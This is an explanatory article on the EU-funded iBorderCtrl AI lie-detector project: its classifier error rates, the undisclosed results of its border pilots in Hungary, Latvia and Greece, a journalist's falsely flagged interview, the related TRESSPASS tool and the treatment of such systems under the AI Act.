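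Using three times as many volunteers did not bring the improvement O'Shea and colleagues had hoped for, at least with a neural network. The comparison is rough, because the earlier percentages may refer to whole answers, which are easier to classify than one-second slots. The most accurate classifier wrongly marked 16% of truthful slots as deceptive and missed 28% of deceptive ones. If these rates applied to travellers, and one in 20 lied, about one in five of those flagged would be lying.

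The study's main conclusion, that eye movements carry the most important clues, has weaker support than its accuracy figures. The researchers ranked the channels using principal component analysis, which finds the measurements that account for most of the variation in the data. This method does not take into account who was lying, so the eye channels may have ranked highly simply because eyes move more than heads. The classifiers did just as well with the 24 top-ranked inputs as with the full set, which suggests that the rest were redundant. But only 16 channels concerned the eyes, so the 24 must have included other inputs, and the test did not isolate eye movements.

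In the Communications of the ACM article *Detecting Deception*, Khan calls the role-play a major limitation because people who know that a lie has no consequences may not show the usual signs of lying. He suggests filming in courts or at border posts. Researchers there would need another way to establish who had lied.

Moving a lie detector out of the laboratory remains difficult, even for systems that analyse sound as well as video. *SVC 2025* (2025), which introduced a competition for such systems, says that earlier researchers had mainly worked within one setting and ignored the effects of changes in surroundings or population. *SVC 2026* (2026), on the second round, reports that models trained on laboratory recordings still often fail in real-world settings. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness and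 adds that most data sets are small because deception is hard to label.

*DecepGPT* (2026) links small data sets to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. Gender may have been such a feature in the suitcase experiment. The paper presents a collection of 1,695 samples as the largest from outside the laboratory.

General-purpose AI has not been an easy substitute, though the evidence here comes from an old model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had it judge whether people were telling the truth. They ran 12 experiments, with more than 19,000 simulated judges in total (Michigan State University, 2025). The model's best result was 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends.

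*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports much greater success with facial expressions and head movements, from which AI judged applicants far more accurately than human interviewers did. But untrained people do little better than chance at spotting lies, so a detector can easily outperform them and still wrongly flag many honest travellers.

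## What happened in the border pilots, and what the project said of them

The consortium set aside the project's third and last year, from September 2018 to August 2019, to try out the system with border staff. In D7.3, its 2017 communication plan, it also promised videos of the trials and a workshop to present the results. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University planned a journal article comparing the laboratory interviews with those in the pilots, where the avatar was to vary its attitude. In two later papers, members of the team analysed role-plays with volunteers, not the pilots.

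### Four land crossings

In January 2019, *AI-controlled checks to boost security and speed up traffic at EU borders* announced trials at "four different crossing points" on the land borders of Greece, Latvia and Hungary. Neither it nor the project's closing summary on CORDIS names the crossings. The summary gives only the kinds of place the partners designed the system for: roads, walkways and train stations.

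The project dealt with land borders from the start, and none of its partners was an airport. Several reports wrongly put the tests at airports, including Meyer's *AI Lie Detector* (Fortune, 2018) and Privacy International's *EU pilots AI lie detectors at airports in Hungary, Latvia, and Greece*.

The most detailed plans concern Greece. On 5 November 2018 Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, petitioned the Greek parliament about the project. Citing the Commission's and the consortium's websites, the group wrote that the pilot would cover the borders with Albania, Bulgaria, North Macedonia and Turkey, and would include pedestrians, cars, buses, and passenger and goods trains. If there were four crossings in total, and Hungary and Latvia had at least one each, Greece had at most two, so its pilot must have been smaller than this plan.

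| | Hungary | Latvia | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | On the Serbian border, name unknown | Unknown | Unknown; plans covered four borders |
| Partners | Hungarian police | State Border Guard | KEMEA, with TrainOSE for trains |
| Dates | At least one test in 2019, before August | Unknown | Unknown |
| Travellers | At least one journalist | Unknown | Unknown |
| Known parts of the test | Avatar interview with lie detection, QR code, fingerprints, face comparison | Unknown | Unknown |

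Homo Digitalis lists a confidential deliverable called *Experimental Design for Pilot Deployment and Evaluation*, which would probably fill many of these gaps.

Reports conflict on when the pilots began and how long they were to last. On 6 November 2018 the Greek news site Metaforespress, citing the French newspaper Les Echos, wrote that the pilots had begun and would last six months. At the end of that month, SecurityBrief Asia still expected them to start soon in *EU to roll out digital lie detectors at border security checkpoints* (2018), as did CORDIS in its January announcement. Courthouse News described a nine-month pilot.

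The order of the tests may explain part of the confusion. According to SecurityBrief Asia, border guards would first get to know the system in a laboratory, and tests "in realistic conditions along the borders" would follow. If the laboratory work began in late 2018 and the border tests in early 2019, most of the dates fit. The closing summary also mentions "two pilot test phases", but it is unclear whether these were the laboratory and border tests or two rounds at the crossings.

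### Who took part

Participation was voluntary. In the article *Greece*, written for the digital rights network EDRi, Chelioudakis (2018) adds that the pilot was "not an authorised law enforcement system". His organisation, Homo Digitalis, wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the effects on data protection or consulted the Greek data protection authority before the pilot.

The consortium defended the pilots on the grounds that participation was voluntary. Its website acknowledged that lie detection would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but argued that during the pilot "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur", as The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* reports. But the software could still be less accurate for some volunteers than for others. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, told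 The Intercept he was worried that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

The Commission later described a much smaller exercise. Home affairs commissioner Johansson (2020), answering Patrick Breyer in *Parliamentary question*, wrote that according to the project the trials had involved "only staff members of the project". This is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's account, in which its reporter took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She later obtained her results through a data access request, so someone had kept a record of at least one outsider. Perhaps the formal trials used only staff and her test was an exception. In that case, the "extensive piloting tests" of the closing summary may have involved few or no ordinary travellers, and would provide little evidence of how well the system works on them.

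### A journalist at the Serbian-Hungarian border

The reporter's interview is the only outside test with a published result. She answered 16 questions honestly, but the system marked four answers as false and scored her 48 out of 100. The Hungarian officer who looked at the result told her that the system suggested further checks, but he did not carry them out.

Travellers do not normally see their score, so someone with a bad score would have no obvious way to challenge it or to learn which answers caused it.

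Four false flags are about what the laboratory results would predict. The detector had an error rate of 24.45% for truthful volunteers it had not seen in training. If that rate applied to each answer, a rough calculation, which neither The Intercept nor the project made, gives:

16 × 0.2445 ≈ 3.9

If the errors were also independent, about 57% of honest travellers would get four or more false flags in such an interview, and only about 1% would get none. In the laboratory, errors clustered in certain people, so more travellers than this would get no false flags, and more would get a very high number.

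The agreement between 3.9 and 4 is not strong evidence that the laboratory rate held at the border, because the reporter's result, treated as 16 independent trials, is compatible with an error rate from about 7% to 52%. One interview can show that the system made mistakes about an honest person, but it is too little data to establish how often that happened.

The developers' papers leave open how the system turned individual answers into a verdict on the traveller. According to the article, the number of false answers determined whether a person counted as medium or high risk. Four out of 16 was evidently enough for the system to suggest further checks, although the score may have played a part too. If four answers flagged as false were enough on their own to trigger extra checks, and the laboratory error rate applied, more than half of honest travellers would face them.

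The score of 48 is harder to interpret. The share of answers the system accepted would be 75, so the score must measure something else. It might be an average on the detector's scale from −1 to +1, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. On the original scale, it would then be only 0.04 from the midpoint, inside the band that the laboratory study labelled "unknown". This is only a guess, because the developers had planned to adjust their thresholds during the pilots and the number might include other checks.

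The magazine describes the avatar as a brown-haired man in a navy blue uniform. The design called for an avatar that matched the traveller's gender, but the reporter was a woman. The pilot version may therefore have lacked this feature, unless the magazine was describing the avatar in general rather than the one she saw.

The officer ignored the system's suggestion, which supports the consortium's argument that a human would make the final decision. But he was taking part in a voluntary trial and may have known that the traveller was a journalist. An officer using an approved system might feel less free to let someone through after a warning.

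### "Promising results" without figures

The closing summary is much more positive. It says the work "was successfully completed and validated the basic concept" and that the pilots produced "very interesting and promising results of individual modules". It does not name the modules or give any results.

The project had set out to investigate whether the system could speed up crossings, cut costs and reduce illegal entries, but the summary does not report how long a check took with and without iBorderCtrl, or how many forged passports the document scanner caught. According to the summary, border guards and managers evaluated several versions of the system and gave "constructive input", so the concept they validated may have been its usability. Their impressions cannot establish whether the lie detector was right.

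The summary also repeats the progress report's claim that iBorderCtrl already had many of the features planned for EES and ETIAS. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the prototype worked.

Breyer asked the Commission how often the deception detector had wrongly flagged people and whether it was biased against certain groups. Johansson answered in March 2020, seven months after the project ended, but gave no figures. She wrote that detailed results were "not available yet" and that the project would publish research reports later that year. She also described the detector as one of several components the project had studied.

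According to Patrick Breyer, the commissioner conceded only after two questions that the project had not evaluated what proportion of people the detector classed as possible liars, how often it erred, or whether it erred more for some groups. The March 2020 answer contains no such admission, so the claim rests on Breyer's account of the later exchange. If he is right, the detector's accuracy in the pilots cannot have been a reason to count it among the modules with promising results.

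If the Commission's description of the trials is correct, the researchers should have been able to measure that accuracy. They would rarely have known whether a real traveller was lying, but they could have used the laboratory method with staff, telling some to lie and others to be honest, and counted the errors. The results would have had the weakness of any role-play, but they would have shown how well the detector worked with new people, other languages and the equipment at the border.

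### Research project or future product?

Johansson also gave the Commission's main defence of the project in her answer, writing that iBorderCtrl was research and "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". According to AlgorithmWatch, the Commission told Reuters in 2021 that it had not expected ready-made technologies or products.

By contrast, the consortium's internal documents emphasise bringing the system to market. AlgorithmWatch quotes D4.1, the report on the software platform, as saying that mainly industrial partners were developing iBorderCtrl in order "to one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". They therefore designed each part to allow "quick real world deployment" once the EU funding ended. D8.5, a progress report, adds that partners had already advertised an expansion of their services based on the project.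 In D7.3, the consortium expected the pilots to help by "maximising market penetration".

These statements are compatible with some of what the Commission said. It could fund research without expecting a finished product, even if the companies it paid hoped to sell one, as Horizon 2020 encouraged them to do. Johansson's claim that the project did not envisage piloting a working system is less defensible, because the consortium had planned pilots with end users since at least 2017 and reported in its closing summary that it had tested the complete system. The best case for her wording is that the prototype never had the power to decide whether anyone could enter the EU.

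In the passages of D7.3 that Breyer uncovered, the consortium acknowledged that existing legislation did not cover some of its technologies and that "a statutory legal basis will be required" for them. It listed most of the system's functions as needing legal changes, including the lie detector, the social media search, the document checks, the radar for hidden people and the risk score.

To encourage such reforms, the partners planned to send information to members of the European and national parliaments, the Commission's home affairs department, interior ministries, police forces and Frontex, the EU's border agency. They were more cautious about the general public. They wrote that some citizens might reject the technology on ethical grounds, and that "a controversial public debate" might hinder the policies that iBorderCtrl needed.

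Breyer concludes that the project used EU research money to lobby for restrictions on fundamental rights. The plan shows that the partners wanted the law to change and had considered whom to persuade, but not that they asked anyone to change it. The same chapter advises against asking policy makers for new legislation at that stage, because the technology and the legal assessment might still change, and recommends giving them only basic information. The plan dates from the project's first year, so the partners' actions over the following two years would be better evidence of whether they lobbied.

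The consortium was presenting iBorderCtrl to possible users long before the pilots. In June 2017, one partner showed the system to Estonian border guards, and the consortium presented it at a Frontex workshop in Warsaw. Such presentations are normal because EU projects must publicise their work, but they also served the project's commercial plans.

### What came afterwards

No country is known to have adopted iBorderCtrl after the pilots. Parts of the work continued in other research projects. AlgorithmWatch found that FLEXI-cross, a later border project, promised in its grant agreement to use iBorderCtrl's experience with mobile equipment and with shortening the time spent on each traveller.

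The project closest to the lie detector was TRESSPASS, which ran from 2018 to 2021 and also received Horizon 2020 money. It studied border checks whose strictness depends on a traveller's estimated risk, and according to CORDIS it covered air, sea and land borders. One of its 17 components, the Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool (MMCAT), recorded a person's posture, head movements and facial expressions during an interview.

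TNO, a Dutch research institute, and the company VicarVision developed MMCAT, as TNO's *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS* (2026) explains. Neither had been a partner in iBorderCtrl, although AlgorithmWatch attributes MMCAT to that project's consortium. The TRESSPASS team did use iBorderCtrl's results "where it had access to them" (in translation), which suggests that even another EU-funded project could not see all of them.

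TNO rejects the name "lie detector" for its tool. A trained officer conducted the interview and interpreted the recordings, and the tool gave no verdict. This removes one of the main problems with ADDS, where nobody watched the interview as it happened. But TNO's tool differs less from a lie detector than TNO suggests. Its developers chose which movements to record partly by looking for signs of lying in a card-game experiment. A TRESSPASS document quoted by AlgorithmWatch says such movements could point to insincerity or nervousness and "thus influence the level of risk" assigned to the person.

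Two of the three TRESSPASS pilots used MMCAT, and only on volunteers who had given explicit consent. The border guards who saw it thought it could be useful. As with iBorderCtrl, this is evidence of the guards' opinions, not of the tool's accuracy, though TNO openly says it only wanted to study their opinions. TNO also says it has not developed the tool further.

MMCAT returned to the news in 2026, when *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026) presented it as a new device for border guards. The project had ended five years earlier, and no real traveller ever faced the tool. The article also reports that Magnus Brunner, the migration commissioner, told the European Parliament that the Commission had never paid for projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" for border checks, and was not doing so now.

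This statement depends largely on the word "specifically". The EU paid the entire cost of iBorderCtrl, and a lie detector for border checks was one of its central modules, though the project also worked on palm scanners and radar. TNO names iBorderCtrl as a project that, unlike TNO's own, tried to detect lies. Brunner also said that EU-funded research had improved understanding of how reliable these technologies are. The Commission has not yet pointed to a published error rate from the iBorderCtrl pilots that would support this.

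In *False incrimination and discrimination*, a press release that followed the March 2020 answer, Patrick Breyer says that the Manchester researchers who developed the lie detector were in talks to sell it to law firms, banks and insurance companies. He names no buyer, and the talks may not have led to a sale.

### Lie detectors under the AI Act

When the pilots took place, the EU had no law specifically on AI lie detectors at borders. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI that infers emotions at work and in schools, but not in migration, an omission AlgorithmWatch criticises. It classes lie detectors and similar tools for border authorities as high-risk rather than banning them. Their developers and users must meet requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

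This classification does not authorise a border force to use a lie detector, so the legal basis that the iBorderCtrl partners called for in 2017 would still have to come from other legislation. Their wider idea was to give low-risk travellers a lighter check, but according to TNO, the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's main law on border checks, mostly allowed guards to tighten checks on selected people, not relax them.

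TNO also suggests that the AI Act might not restrict such tools when they are used for national security, which the Act excludes from its scope. It attributes this reasoning to TRESSPASS, which used it while the Act was still in preparation, and says that the exclusion might no longer hold for a traveller whom earlier screening had found harmless. The argument looks weak for a system like iBorderCtrl, because the exclusion covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an avatar that asks every visitor about their hotel and luggage has a much wider use.

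The requirements for the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, which include lie detectors at borders, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
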